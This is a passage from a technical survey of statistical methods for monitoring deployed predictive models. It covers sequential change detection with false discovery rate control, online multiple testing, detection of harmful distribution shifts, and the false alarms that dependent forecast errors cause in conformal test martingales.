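Control on fixed dates is enough if the company reviews its robots on the first of every month. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents a procedure with this guarantee. It starts from a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each sensor, whose mean after t steps is at most t if nothing has changed. Dividing each statistic by t gives an e-value, and the procedure applies e-BH to these e-values. For a fixed set of K sensors, the undivided statistic at rank r has to reach Kt/(αr).

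Their procedure also allows sensors to leave and join the network, as happens when a company retires old robots and buys new ones. The choice of active sensors may depend on past data and alarms, but not on future observations. The designer must set a maximum number of active sensors in advance, and this maximum replaces K even when fewer are running.

The threshold rises with time, so the procedure detects late changes more slowly. Its guarantee also does not cover reports whose dates depend on the data, such as one the operator writes as soon as an alarm sounds.

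### Error over patience

An operator who wants the FDR to stay below 5% at every stopping time can apply e-BH to e-processes instead of e-detectors. If nothing ever changes, the monitor then has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging a check, so its ARL is infinite. But as with a single monitor, the detection delay grows with the length of the stable period before a change.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that they call error over patience. They divide the error at the time of the report by the expected monitoring time up to then:

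error over patience = largest possible value of (error at time τ) / (mean of τ).

The maximum covers all dates of change and all stopping rules τ with a finite mean. The error can be any of the three measures in the first table. If the ratio for the FDR is at most α, a report that comes after B days on average has an FDR of at most αB. A company that will replace its robots after 400 days and wants an FDR of at most 5% can therefore set α to 0.05/400, or 0.000125. The report may then come at the first alarm, the fifth alarm or any other time the operator chooses within those 400 days.

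The same α guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, or 8,000 days. But the permitted FDR grows with the expected wait and reaches 100% at 8,000 days, where the bound no longer limits it. The expected wait also depends on the true process, which the operator doesn't know, so in practice the FDR guarantee needs a maximum duration.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas control the error over patience by giving each check an e-detector, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and comparing the values without dividing by time. Their e-d-BH rule flags the r checks with the largest values, where r is the largest rank at which the value is at least K/(αr). The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that the mean of each sound check's statistic is at most the expected time elapsed instead of 1. Their e-d-Bonferroni rule uses the threshold K/α for every check and controls the expected number of false alarms over patience.

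e-d-BH detects late changes faster than the version with e-processes. Suppose there are 100 checks, the company wants an FDR of at most 5% over 5,000 days, and one check shifts by 0.5 after 2,500 days. By the rough calculation used earlier, e-d-BH takes about 129 days to flag the shift. E-processes with starting weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) take about 186 days, but their guarantee has no time limit.

Real failures shorten the average wait that e-d-BH guarantees before the first false alarm. With α = 0.000125 and no real failures, that wait is at least 8,000 days. If nine checks have really failed, a false alarm can appear in a report with nine true ones, and the guaranteed average falls to 800 days. Under e-d-Bonferroni it remains 8,000 days.

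Both guarantees apply to the checks on the monitor's list at the time of the report. A check can leave the list if its evidence later weakens, so a log of every check ever listed may contain a larger share of false alarms.

### What the simulations found

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these rules on 100 independent streams of normal errors over 400 steps. From step 101, either 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by 0.5. The table shows how often each rule raised a false alarm when nothing changed, and how many steps after the change it needed to name 80% of the changed streams together.

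| Rule | Threshold at rank r | Runs with a false alarm | Steps, 10 changes | Steps, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Shiryaev–Roberts monitors | 8,000 | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,000t/r | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 800,000/r | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 800,000 | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |

Without a correction for the number of checks, at least one of the hundred separate monitors raised a false alarm in almost every run, even though each has at most a 5% chance of doing so within 400 steps. Correcting for this with e-d-BH delayed detection by only 9 steps when half of the streams changed and by 23 when a tenth did.

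The rule of Lee and colleagues was faster than e-d-BH because its threshold is lower until step 400. It raised a false alarm in slightly more than 5% of runs, which doesn't contradict its guarantee because that guarantee applies only at fixed dates. An operator with a fixed review date would do better with this rule, but only e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni provide a guarantee for an operator who acts on the first alarm.

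When 50 streams changed at step 251, the first report from e-d-BH came about 29 steps later and named only two of them on average. Engineers therefore can't assume that the model still fits on the checks missing from a first report.

The bets in these runs used the true size of the shift, which favours every method in the table. In further simulations with heavy-tailed and correlated errors, where the bets used only the sign of each error, e-d-BH still identified changed streams sooner than e-d-Bonferroni. This advantage depends on several failures occurring at once. If the number of streams stays fixed and α tends to zero, both rules approach the shortest possible delay.

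Identifying which checks have failed takes longer than detecting that something has failed. In another experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas tuned several methods to an ARL of about 1,000 and shifted 25 of 50 streams by 0.4. A method that adds up the CUSUM statistics of all streams on the log scale raised the alarm after 8 steps on average, and e-d-BH after 27. With only five changed streams, the delays were 37 and 44 steps. The faster method can pool weak evidence from many streams, but flagging a particular stream requires evidence from that stream. An operator can run a global monitor for an early warning and e-d-BH to locate the fault, if the two share the error budget.

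### An endless series of new checks

So far we have assumed that the number of checks is known from the start, but engineers also add checks over the years for new districts, new sensors or new versions of the model. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) points out that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. In an open-ended series, the significance level of each new test can depend only on earlier decisions.

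Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the first method of this kind, alpha-investing, in 2008. It keeps a budget of permitted error that changes after each test. Suppose the engineers start with 0.05 and run each test at level 0.01. A test that rejects its null hypothesis adds 0.05 to the budget, and a test that doesn't subtracts 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. After four tests without a rejection, only 0.0096 is left, which is too little for a fifth at the same level. They can avoid running out by using a fixed fraction of the remaining budget each time, but the levels then shrink quickly. The method controls the expected number of false alarms divided by one plus the expected number of all alarms, a quantity related to the FDR.

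LORD, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, fixes in advance how to divide the error allowance among tests. It uses a sequence of weights that add up to 1, such as 1/(s(s + 1)) for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each discovery adds to the allowance, and LORD divides the added amount among later tests according to these weights. If a discovery adds 0.05, the next test receives 0.025 and the tenth test after the discovery receives 0.00045. Frequent discoveries keep the significance levels high however long the series has run, but the levels fall towards zero during a long stretch without discoveries.

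The basic guarantee of LORD requires independent p-values, which is unrealistic for checks that share a robot and its data. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, propose e-LOND, which controls the FDR at every fixed point in the series under any dependence. With the weights γ₁, γ₂, … again adding up to at most 1, the level for check t is

αₜ = α γₜ (D + 1),

where D is the number of discoveries among the earlier checks. The rule names check t if its e-value reaches 1/αₜ. Each discovery increases the levels of all later checks because a longer list can contain more false alarms without exceeding the same false share.

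The next table gives the thresholds for α = 0.05 and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)). The figures in brackets are the days an e-process with a growth rate of 0.125 takes to reach each threshold.

| Check | No earlier discoveries | Discoveries in 10% of earlier checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 (30 days) | 40 (30 days) |
| 101st | 206,000 (98 days) | 18,700 (79 days) |
| 1,001st | 20 million (135 days) | 199,000 (98 days) |

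The budget runs low even with regular discoveries, and much faster without them. A model that has fitted well for years produces no discoveries, so its newest checks start with the strictest thresholds. These thresholds can make a discovery almost impossible for a test with a fixed amount of data. An e-process can keep collecting evidence, so a small budget only delays a discovery.

Xu and Ramdas compared e-LOND with a version of LORD that leaves out earlier results that might depend on the current one. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, e-LOND had more power once each hypothesis depended on roughly the 150 to 250 before it. The version of LORD made more discoveries when the dependence was shorter, but using it requires knowing in advance how far the dependence extends.

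Because e-LOND decides about each check only once, it cannot use later discoveries to reconsider earlier checks. The method in Fisher (2021), *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, lets the analyst revise each decision until a set deadline. The online e-BH rule in Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, has no deadline. It can add an earlier check to the list of discoveries at any time, but it never removes one.

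The ten checks from the start of this section show the difference. Suppose they arrive one at a time, with the largest e-values first, and each has a weight of 1/10. Until it makes a discovery, e-LOND requires an e-value of 200. The first check falls below that threshold, and so do the rest, so e-LOND makes no discoveries. Online e-BH also makes no discovery after the first check. When the second arrives with an e-value of 120, both checks exceed the threshold of 100 for two discoveries, and the rule reports them together. It adds the third when that check arrives with an e-value of 70.

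Fischer and colleagues prove that the largest share of false discoveries the list ever contains has a mean of at most α, under any dependence between the e-values. The guarantee therefore also covers an operator who reports at the first discovery. It is compatible with Dandapanthula and Ramdas's result because, if every check is sound and α is 5%, the chance of ever flagging one is at most 5%, however many checks the engineers add.

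## Separating harmful misfit from harmless misfit

With enough data, a monitor that tests for exact fit will detect errors too small to matter. Suppose the delivery robot also predicts its own position one second ahead, and these predictions are too low by 0.02 standard deviations. A gambler who bets on exactly this bias gains 0.02²/2, or 0.0002, per observation in log wealth, so her wealth reaches 20 after about 15,000 observations. At one observation a second, that takes about four hours. The standard normal mixture, which can be used when the bias is unknown, takes about eleven hours.

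The alarm is correct, because the predictions are biased. But the bias only raises the chance of an error above four standard deviations from one in 31,600 to one in 29,000, which is no reason to stop the robot. If the daily forecasts of round length had the same bias, the gambler would need 41 years to detect it. Whether such a small bias sets off an alarm therefore depends mostly on how fast the data arrive, and hardly at all on how much harm the bias does.

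### A tolerance in the null hypothesis

The remedy is to test whether the misfit exceeds a tolerance. Robust models do this with a set of admissible distributions. For the position errors, the engineers could use the null hypothesis that the mean error is at most 0.1. A likelihood ratio for a larger mean against 0.1 is a fair bet under every mean the null hypothesis allows. If the true mean is μ, the best such bet grows at a rate of (μ − 0.1)²/2. The table compares the average number of observations before an alarm when the threshold is 20 and the best bet is used in each case.

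| True bias | Testing for exact fit | Testing for a bias above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15,000 | at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm |
| 0.12 | 416 | 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 37 |

The tolerance barely delays the alarm for a large bias but quadruples the time needed to detect a bias twice the tolerance. A bias just above the tolerance is as hard to detect as a bias of 0.02 was without it.

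Someone also has to choose the tolerance, because it can't be determined from the data. The monitor will never report a bias of 0.09, however long it runs, and whether that matters depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose the robot loses its satellite signal and estimates its position by adding up an hour of one-second predictions. A bias of 0.02 is harmless over one second, but over the hour it adds up to 72 standard deviations, more than the roughly 60 from random errors, which partly cancel.

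### Monitoring the loss

Engineers can set the tolerance on the consequences of misfit instead. They choose a loss, such as 1 for a late delivery and 0 for a punctual one, and monitor its expected value, called the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis

average risk since deployment ≤ risk before deployment + tolerance, at every step.

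The monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the earlier risk from a sample of past cases, and a confidence sequence for the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower end of the confidence sequence exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. When the null hypothesis is true, this can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. If each is 2.5%, for example, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

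The method allows the data to drift in any way, as long as the observations are independent, but it requires a bounded loss. A log score, for example, can be arbitrarily bad on a single observation, so no finite sample can bound its average without further assumptions.

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 past cases and a tolerance of five percentage points. The upper bound on the earlier risk was about 2.5 points above the estimate, so an alarm typically required the risk to rise by more than 7.5 points. The monitor would therefore usually miss a rise of six points, which their definition counts as harmful. A larger sample of past cases narrows the 2.5-point gap, and a fixed limit, such as "at most 20% of deliveries late", removes it.

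They also tested image classifiers on artificially corrupted pictures. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points, only moving the digit within the picture consistently did harm, although this corruption looks the mildest to a human eye. In another test, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the set left out the correct label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised this loss by more than the tolerance of five points. The fog did less harm when they made the sets larger, so the same change in the data can be harmful or harmless depending on what the system does with its predictions.

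When risk is averaged over all rounds since deployment, an increase takes longer to show the later it happens. Suppose 10% of deliveries are late for 1,000 rounds, and then the share jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of five points, the null hypothesis remains true for the next 333 rounds because the average stays at or below 15%. If the jump comes after 10,000 rounds, the null remains true for another 3,333. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore suggest starting a new test at every step, as change detectors do. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

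### A limit on the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, drop the average. Their null hypothesis is that the risk at every step, given the past, is at most a limit ε. If z is the loss, between 0 and 1, the gambler's bet pays

1 + λ(z − ε),

where she chooses λ between 0 and 1/ε before each outcome. This bet is fair whenever the risk is within the limit, even if the observations depend on one another.

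Suppose the limit is 10% late deliveries and the true share is 20%. The best λ is 1.11, which doubles the gambler's wealth after a late delivery and multiplies it by 0.89 after a punctual one. Her log wealth then grows by 0.044 per round on average, so her wealth reaches 20 after about 67 rounds. In practice she estimates λ from past losses, and Timans and colleagues set it to zero whenever the average of those losses is below the limit. If she uses only recent losses, she can keep most of her money through a good period and start betting again soon after a change.

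This null hypothesis becomes false as soon as the risk exceeds the limit, even for an hour. An operator who cares about the yearly average may find alarms about such brief excesses unnecessary, while one responsible for collisions probably will not.

Timans and colleagues monitored many possible settings of a classifier at once, with a separate bet against each. In one experiment, the classifier had to reject pictures of house numbers mixed into a stream of ordinary photographs. As the share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps, the monitor ruled out more and more settings until none remained. An operator can check whether any settings remain to tell if changing the setting would be enough or if the model itself needs an update. The 10% bound on false alarms applied to each setting separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting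 has survived.

In another experiment, a classifier was trained on eleven years of satellite images and then labelled land use in images from the next five. The betting monitor had the shortest delays of the methods with a false alarm guarantee. A running average of the losses was faster but ruled out some settings too early. That average had no confidence bound, so the comparison is not evidence against the rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which has one.

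### Adapting to new inputs with WATCH

Like PITMonitor, which can raise an alarm when calibration improves, conformal test martingales respond to any change in the distribution of the scores they rank, whether good or bad. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrated this with a classifier built for data in which one class made up 25% of cases. In one simulation, this share drifted from 10% to 45% without causing substantial harm. In another, it drifted from 50% to 85% and the harm was substantial. The martingales behaved much the same in both.

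Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, modify these martingales so that they adapt to changes in the inputs. Suppose long routes made up 20% of the robot's rounds in the past and now make up 60%. The forecast is off by more than ten minutes on 30% of long routes and 5% of short ones, and neither figure has changed. Such errors made up

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%

of past rounds, but now make up 20%. An ordinary conformal martingale would find too many new errors in the top tenth of the ranking, and its wealth could grow.

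WATCH weights each past round by the current frequency of its inputs divided by their earlier frequency. Each past long route counts as three, and each past short one as half. In the weighted record, errors above ten minutes make up 20% of rounds, as they do now, so the gambler can profit only if the relation between route and duration has changed or the weights are wrong.

A second martingale, which monitors only the inputs, determines when the weighting starts and helps to diagnose an alarm. If both martingales have detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct, for example to routes unlike any in the past record. If only the main martingale has, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. Neither conclusion is certain, because the input martingale may have been too slow to detect a change, and both kinds of change can happen together.

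The false alarm guarantee also depends on the weights, which software has to estimate from data. The null hypothesis includes the claim that these estimates are close to the true weights, so an alarm may mean only that the estimates were poor.

In three experiments on tabular data, the inputs changed after 500 steps, but the coverage of the prediction intervals didn't fall below its 90% target. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three datasets, while the weighted one avoided them and gave narrower intervals. On corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. It missed slightly more real changes when the corruption was light and slightly fewer when it was heavy.

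Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with the loss monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The table shows the average detection delay in steps, first for versions with a false alarm probability of at most 1%, then for restarting versions with an ARL of 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% | Loss monitor, 1% | WATCH, restarting | Loss monitor, restarting |
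|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 176 | 985 | 150 | 224 |
| Bike sharing | 183 | 685 | 145 | 163 |
| Medical expenditure | 121 | 514 | 104 | 107 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast as the other method under the stricter guarantee, but only slightly faster on two datasets when both methods could restart. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from using the average since deployment. Ordinary conformal martingales had almost the same delays as WATCH, so the weighting did not make WATCH faster.

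WATCH and a loss monitor can also differ in which misfit they count as harmless. In the route example, large errors have become twice as common. WATCH treats this as an expected result of the new routes and widens the prediction intervals in response. A loss monitor that counts errors above ten minutes would raise an alarm, and a company that has promised punctual deliveries would want that alarm.

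### Which loans prepay

Sometimes engineers know in advance which kind of change they want to ignore. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and pay off their old loans early, so a bank's model may predict far too few prepayments while still ranking the borrowers correctly. In the preprint *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) builds a test that ignores the overall number. The model gives each loan a score θ, the logarithm of its predicted odds of prepayment, and the true log odds are assumed to be

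α + βθ.

The level α raises or lowers all the loans' predictions together, while the slope β measures how strongly the scores are related to prepayment. If the model is exactly right, α is 0 and β is 1.

The test takes each month's number of prepayments as given and asks only which loans they were. Suppose exactly one of two loans prepays, and the model gave the first twice the odds of the second. The probability that it was the first is 2/3 if the slope is 1, 0.59 if the slope is 0.5 and 1/2 if the slope is 0. The level multiplies both loans' odds by the same factor, so it cancels. For a whole portfolio, the probability of a particular set of m prepaid loans is

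exp(βT) / Z(β),

where T is the sum of their scores and Z(β) is the sum of the same expression over all sets of m loans. A likelihood ratio between two slopes is then a fair bet whatever the level does. The outcomes must be independent once the past and the month's level are known, so a refinancing offer limited to one region could break the guarantee.

Xu applied the test to mortgages from Freddie Mac, an American company that buys home loans. The slope in the initial period was 0.759. After allowing for uncertainty and a tolerance of 0.10, the test checked for a slope below 0.646. From January 2016 to August 2025 it raised no alarm for either a model retrained every year or one frozen in 2015. A separate monitor of the level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The bank would therefore have had reason to correct the predicted number of prepayments, but no evidence that the relation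 between scores and prepayment had weakened beyond the tolerance.

A third monitor, which looks for any change in the slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. The frozen model's slope was about 0.76 over the whole period, well above the boundary, so this is a change the test with a tolerance is designed not to report. The same monitor signalled a rise for the retrained model in August 2019.

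Xu also examined the AUC, which banks often track. It is the probability that a randomly chosen loan that prepaid had a higher score than a randomly chosen loan that did not. Simulations with a fixed slope reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%). Most of that variation therefore probably came from chance and changes in the portfolio, so an alarm on the AUC alone would have been hard to interpret.

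### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these methods need the true outcomes. If the outcomes arrive a month late, Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor keeps its guarantee, but its alarms are also a month late. In fraud detection and medicine the wait can be much longer, and some outcomes never become known.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) handle missing outcomes by using a second model to predict the first model's error from its inputs. They choose a cut-off using past cases with known outcomes, and flag a case as probably having a large error if its predicted error is above the cut-off. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and raises an alarm when that share rises too far.

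The second model does not need to be very accurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors. It still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, depending on its accuracy. Usually less than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, although this share sometimes reached 40%.

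The false alarm guarantee requires that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after deployment. Suppose that before deployment 10% of rounds had large errors and the second model wrongly flagged another 2%, and that the tolerance is five points. If the risk stays within the tolerance and the assumption holds, the monitor flags at most

10% + 5% + 2% = 17%

of rounds on average. Now suppose the robot moves to a hilly district, where the second model expects large errors but the first model predicts well. The flagged share could rise to 30% and set off a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their experiments, but without outcomes an operator cannot check it.

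The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, the predicted errors also stay the same, and no monitor that uses only inputs can detect the change. The preprint *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* illustrates this with about 590,000 card transactions and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the outcomes. Its substitute measures detected every change that affected the inputs and none that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of change by making their transactions look ordinary. The preprint also includes a warning against estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence. That estimate is good only while the model is calibrated, and it tends to be too optimistic once the relation has changed.

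A few true outcomes remove the need for assumptions about the substitute. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model supply the missing outcomes and then correct for its mistakes:

estimated risk = average substitute loss on unchecked cases + average of (true loss − substitute loss) on checked cases.

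Suppose the substitute's estimate of the share of late deliveries is 12% among unchecked rounds and 14% among checked rounds, where the true share is 20%. Adding the 6-point gap to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 18%. This estimate is right on average however bad the substitute is, because the substitute's errors appear in both terms and cancel. A poor substitute only makes the estimate noisier.

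Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor with one checked case and fifteen unchecked ones at each step. For a classifier of increasingly noisy images, the risk exceeded the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the checked cases raised it at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true outcomes, never raised it during the run. For a language model answering questions, the risk exceeded the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530. The substitute outcomes thus shortened the delay by only 12% to 20%. These runs allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, so an operator who wants at most 5% would have to wait longer.

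The checked cases must also be a representative sample. A company that learns about late deliveries only from complaints does not have one, but it could get one by phoning a few randomly chosen customers every day.

### A loss chosen in advance

The main objection to monitoring losses is that engineers have to decide beforehand what counts as harm. If they count only late deliveries, the monitor will not detect that the model underestimates how much battery power the robot uses on hills, as long as the robot always returns with some charge left. If the company later doubles the length of the rounds, this error will strand robots. A test of fit on the battery forecasts could detect the error while it is still harmless.

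The objection is strongest for a world model that people consult on many questions, such as the one in the Scientist AI proposal, because no single loss covers all the answers. It also applies to a model that a robot uses for planning, because the measured loss covers only the actions the robot has taken. If the model wrongly predicts that an icy shortcut is safe, the loss stays low until the usual road closes and the robot takes the shortcut. A test of fit on past outcomes would also miss this error, since the robot has no data from the shortcut.

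Where the data do exist, a narrow loss is less risky if the company keeps every forecast and outcome. When the company plans longer rounds, its engineers can define a new loss for battery use and run the test on the stored record from the first day, with each bet still depending only on earlier outcomes. The false alarm guarantee holds if they chose the loss because of the new plan, not because they had noticed something suspicious in the record.

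## When dependence and adaptation break the guarantee

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only while the null hypothesis being tested is true. If that hypothesis is false for a reason the operator does not care about, the monitor can raise any number of alarms without violating its guarantee.

Suppose the delivery robot's model forecasts, every evening, the total length of the next seven rounds. Totals forecast on successive evenings share six rounds, so one unusually long round raises seven totals in a row, even if every forecast is right. A test of exchangeability will eventually detect that large errors cluster. Its alarm is correct, because reordering the errors would break up the clusters, but an operator would be wrong to conclude that the model has stopped fitting.

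### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

In the preprint *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how often such alarms occur in a realistic system. They used three pretrained neural networks for time-series forecasting (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) without further training. Each network forecast the next 96 values of a series. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive, then corrected the forecasts with a slope and an intercept for each of the 96 steps. They tested the system on five public data streams: two from electrical transformers and three covering weather, electricity use and traffic.

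The monitor used the same errors that guided these corrections. At each step, the software divided each of the 96 squared errors by the variance the filter expected and summed the results into a score. A conformal test martingale ranked this score among the last 250, raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20, and then reset its wealth to one.

Han and Qu ran three versions of the system, one with a different learner, on every combination of network and stream. With three random seeds each, this made 135 runs. They had added no faults to the data, yet every run raised at least one alarm. With exchangeable scores and a valid 5% guarantee, at most about seven runs would be expected to raise any. Each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms, and half had raised their first by step 460.

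Data without added faults can still contain real changes, so these counts do not prove that every alarm was false. Han and Qu tested the monitor itself on independent random scores, which are exchangeable, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Ville's inequality does not strictly cover this monitor, because its sliding window and restarts depart from the textbook construction. But in a follow-up preprint from October, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the textbook version on saved scores from the same streams, and it raised an alarm in all 180 runs.

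Han and Qu also built two change detectors from the same p-values, a CUSUM e-detector and a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, but these did no better. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with an expected 1.3 to 5.2 under the null hypothesis.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Han and colleagues raised it to 100 million, and the textbook monitor still gave alarms in 80 of 90 runs. Switching to a bet that gains much wealth only from very small p-values reduced this to 5 of 90 runs, but that bet lost wealth at nearly all other steps. By 60% of the way through each run, its log wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, far too low to recover soon after a real change.

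### Overlapping targets

Han and colleagues showed that overlap between forecasts is enough to cause such alarms. Two successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their target values. Suppose that the forecasts are right, the errors are independent, and zᵢ is the standardised error for step i. The score of the forecast whose first target is step i is then

sᵢ = zᵢ² + zᵢ₊₁² + … + zᵢ₊₉₅².

The next score drops the first term and adds a new one at the end. Scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and falls to zero once they are 96 or more steps apart. Exchangeability requires every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution, so these scores are not exchangeable, even though the forecasts are right.

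The gambler profits because she is paid several times for the same errors. In this monitor, a high score gets a low p-value, and one of the bets pays 0.5/√p. At p = 0.05 it pays 2.24, and four such payouts in a row multiply her wealth by 25. The chance that four given p-values are all 0.05 or less is one in 160,000 if the scores are independent, but it is higher when targets overlap, because one unusually high score makes the next few likely to be high too.

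To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing changed. In one version, each forecast had 96 freshly drawn target errors, while in the other, the targets overlapped as they do in a real series. The table shows in how many of 60 runs the textbook monitor raised an alarm. The ranges come from repeating the random tie-breaking three times.

| How the scores were computed | Fresh targets | Overlapping targets |
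|---|---|---|
| With the true distribution of the errors | 2–3 | 58–59 |
| By an adapter that was still learning | 1–2 | 54–55 |

On the real streams, overlap made existing dependence worse. Han and colleagues ran a separate monitor for each of the 96 horizons, so that no monitor counted the same target twice. Depending on the horizon, between 21 and 90 of the 90 runs still raised an alarm. The median peak log wealth was at most 19 at any one horizon, compared with almost 50 for the combined scores.

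### A noise estimate that is still converging

Adaptation can cause alarms even without overlap. Han and Qu ran the complete system, including the adapter, on synthetic data made of a fixed pattern and independent noise. Each of the 60 runs raised between 33 and 42 alarms, although nothing in the data had changed.

The follow-up found the cause by holding parts of the system fixed. Of 19 variants with the original short warm-up, 11 kept learning the variance of the noise, and all 11 raised an alarm in every run. The other 8 held the variance fixed, and each raised an alarm in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs.

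The filter's first estimate of the noise is too high and falls as data arrive. Because the software divides by this estimate, the scores rise although the errors stay the same. The average score climbed from 90.2 to the correct value of about 96. Even this small rise means that new scores tend to outrank old ones, which the monitor treats as drift. An estimate that is wrong by a constant factor does much less harm. When Han and colleagues held the estimate at three times the true variance, the average score was only about 30, but the monitor raised no alarm because dividing every score by the same number does not change the ranks.

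Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 or 5,000 steps removed the alarms from all 60 synthetic runs. On the real streams, all 45 runs still raised alarms with the noise estimate held fixed. The converging noise estimate thus explains the alarms on the synthetic data but not on the real data.

### What the frozen models' errors showed

The textbook monitor raised alarms even when the networks were frozen and did no learning. When Han and colleagues scored the networks' uncorrected errors against a fixed variance, the monitor raised an alarm in all 45 runs. When they estimated the variance from the 250 most recent errors, it raised one in 39. On four of the five streams, the dependence therefore existed before any adaptation. On the weather stream, the monitor raised an alarm in 3 of 9 runs under the second scoring, compared with all 9 for the adapter, so the adapter seems to have added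 dependence there.

Real change was also easier to detect in the frozen errors. When the experimenters added a lasting shift to the streams, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps, much like the updating model in the section on slow drift. The frozen networks' scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level after 2,000 steps. Within 960 steps of the shift, an e-detector with a threshold of 400 raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen errors and in none on the adapter's. It also raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without a shift.

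Over the rest of the streams, a live detector that used every 96th score caught the shift in 43 of 45 runs, but it raised alarms in 8 of the 45 runs without a shift. The frozen copy's errors also depend on one another, so the guarantee on the detector's average run length (ARL) does not apply. An operator who monitors a frozen copy gets a stronger signal but still needs a separate way to control false alarms.

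### How the response worsened the forecasts

In these experiments, every alarm changed the adapter. The software quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its corrections so that new errors would change those corrections more. For the next 50 steps, it also raised the filter's assumed rate of change and suspended a check that limited the influence of extreme errors.

On the weather stream, this response made a brief disturbance much worse. Han and Qu found that the monitor raised a new alarm every five to ten steps as the disturbance built up, so the response never had time to fade. At the worst step, the mean squared error of the corrected TimesFM 2.5 forecasts reached about 115,000, compared with 9,800 for the same filter without a monitor. The average error over the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two networks, all six runs ended early because the errors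 reached the experimenters' cut-off.

The fourfold increase in uncertainty alone caused this failure in all six runs with those two networks, while making the filter expect faster change caused no failures in nine runs. Across 450 runs, most with deliberately corrupted outcomes, Han and colleagues cut failures from 60 to 1 by removing only the fourfold increase.

Most of these failures depended on an unrealistic test condition, in which the filter received all 96 outcomes as soon as it made the forecast. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, only 2 of 450 runs failed. Even then, for all three networks, the monitored filter had a larger final error on the clean weather stream than the unmonitored one. The response also failed at its main purpose, which was to speed up adaptation after real breaks. On synthetic data with such breaks, the monitored filter took 128 to 155 steps on average to adapt,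 compared with 95 to 128 without a monitor.

The check on extreme errors was more useful, and it needs no martingale. Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the outcomes on one transformer stream with isolated spikes. The error rose by 332% without any protection and by 15% with the check but without the rest of the response. Neither version worked well when the corruption lasted.

Both preprints mainly cover one family of adapters on five public streams. Runs with different seeds replay the same data, so 135 runs provide much less evidence than 135 independent trials. Under realistic feedback, the adapter also forecast worse than the frozen network in 29 of 30 comparisons, so the damage from alarms may be smaller in other systems. The alarms are less specific to this adapter, since ORCA, a published method that improved the forecasts on the four streams other than weather, also set off the textbook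 monitor in all 45 runs.

### Exchangeability and one-step predictions

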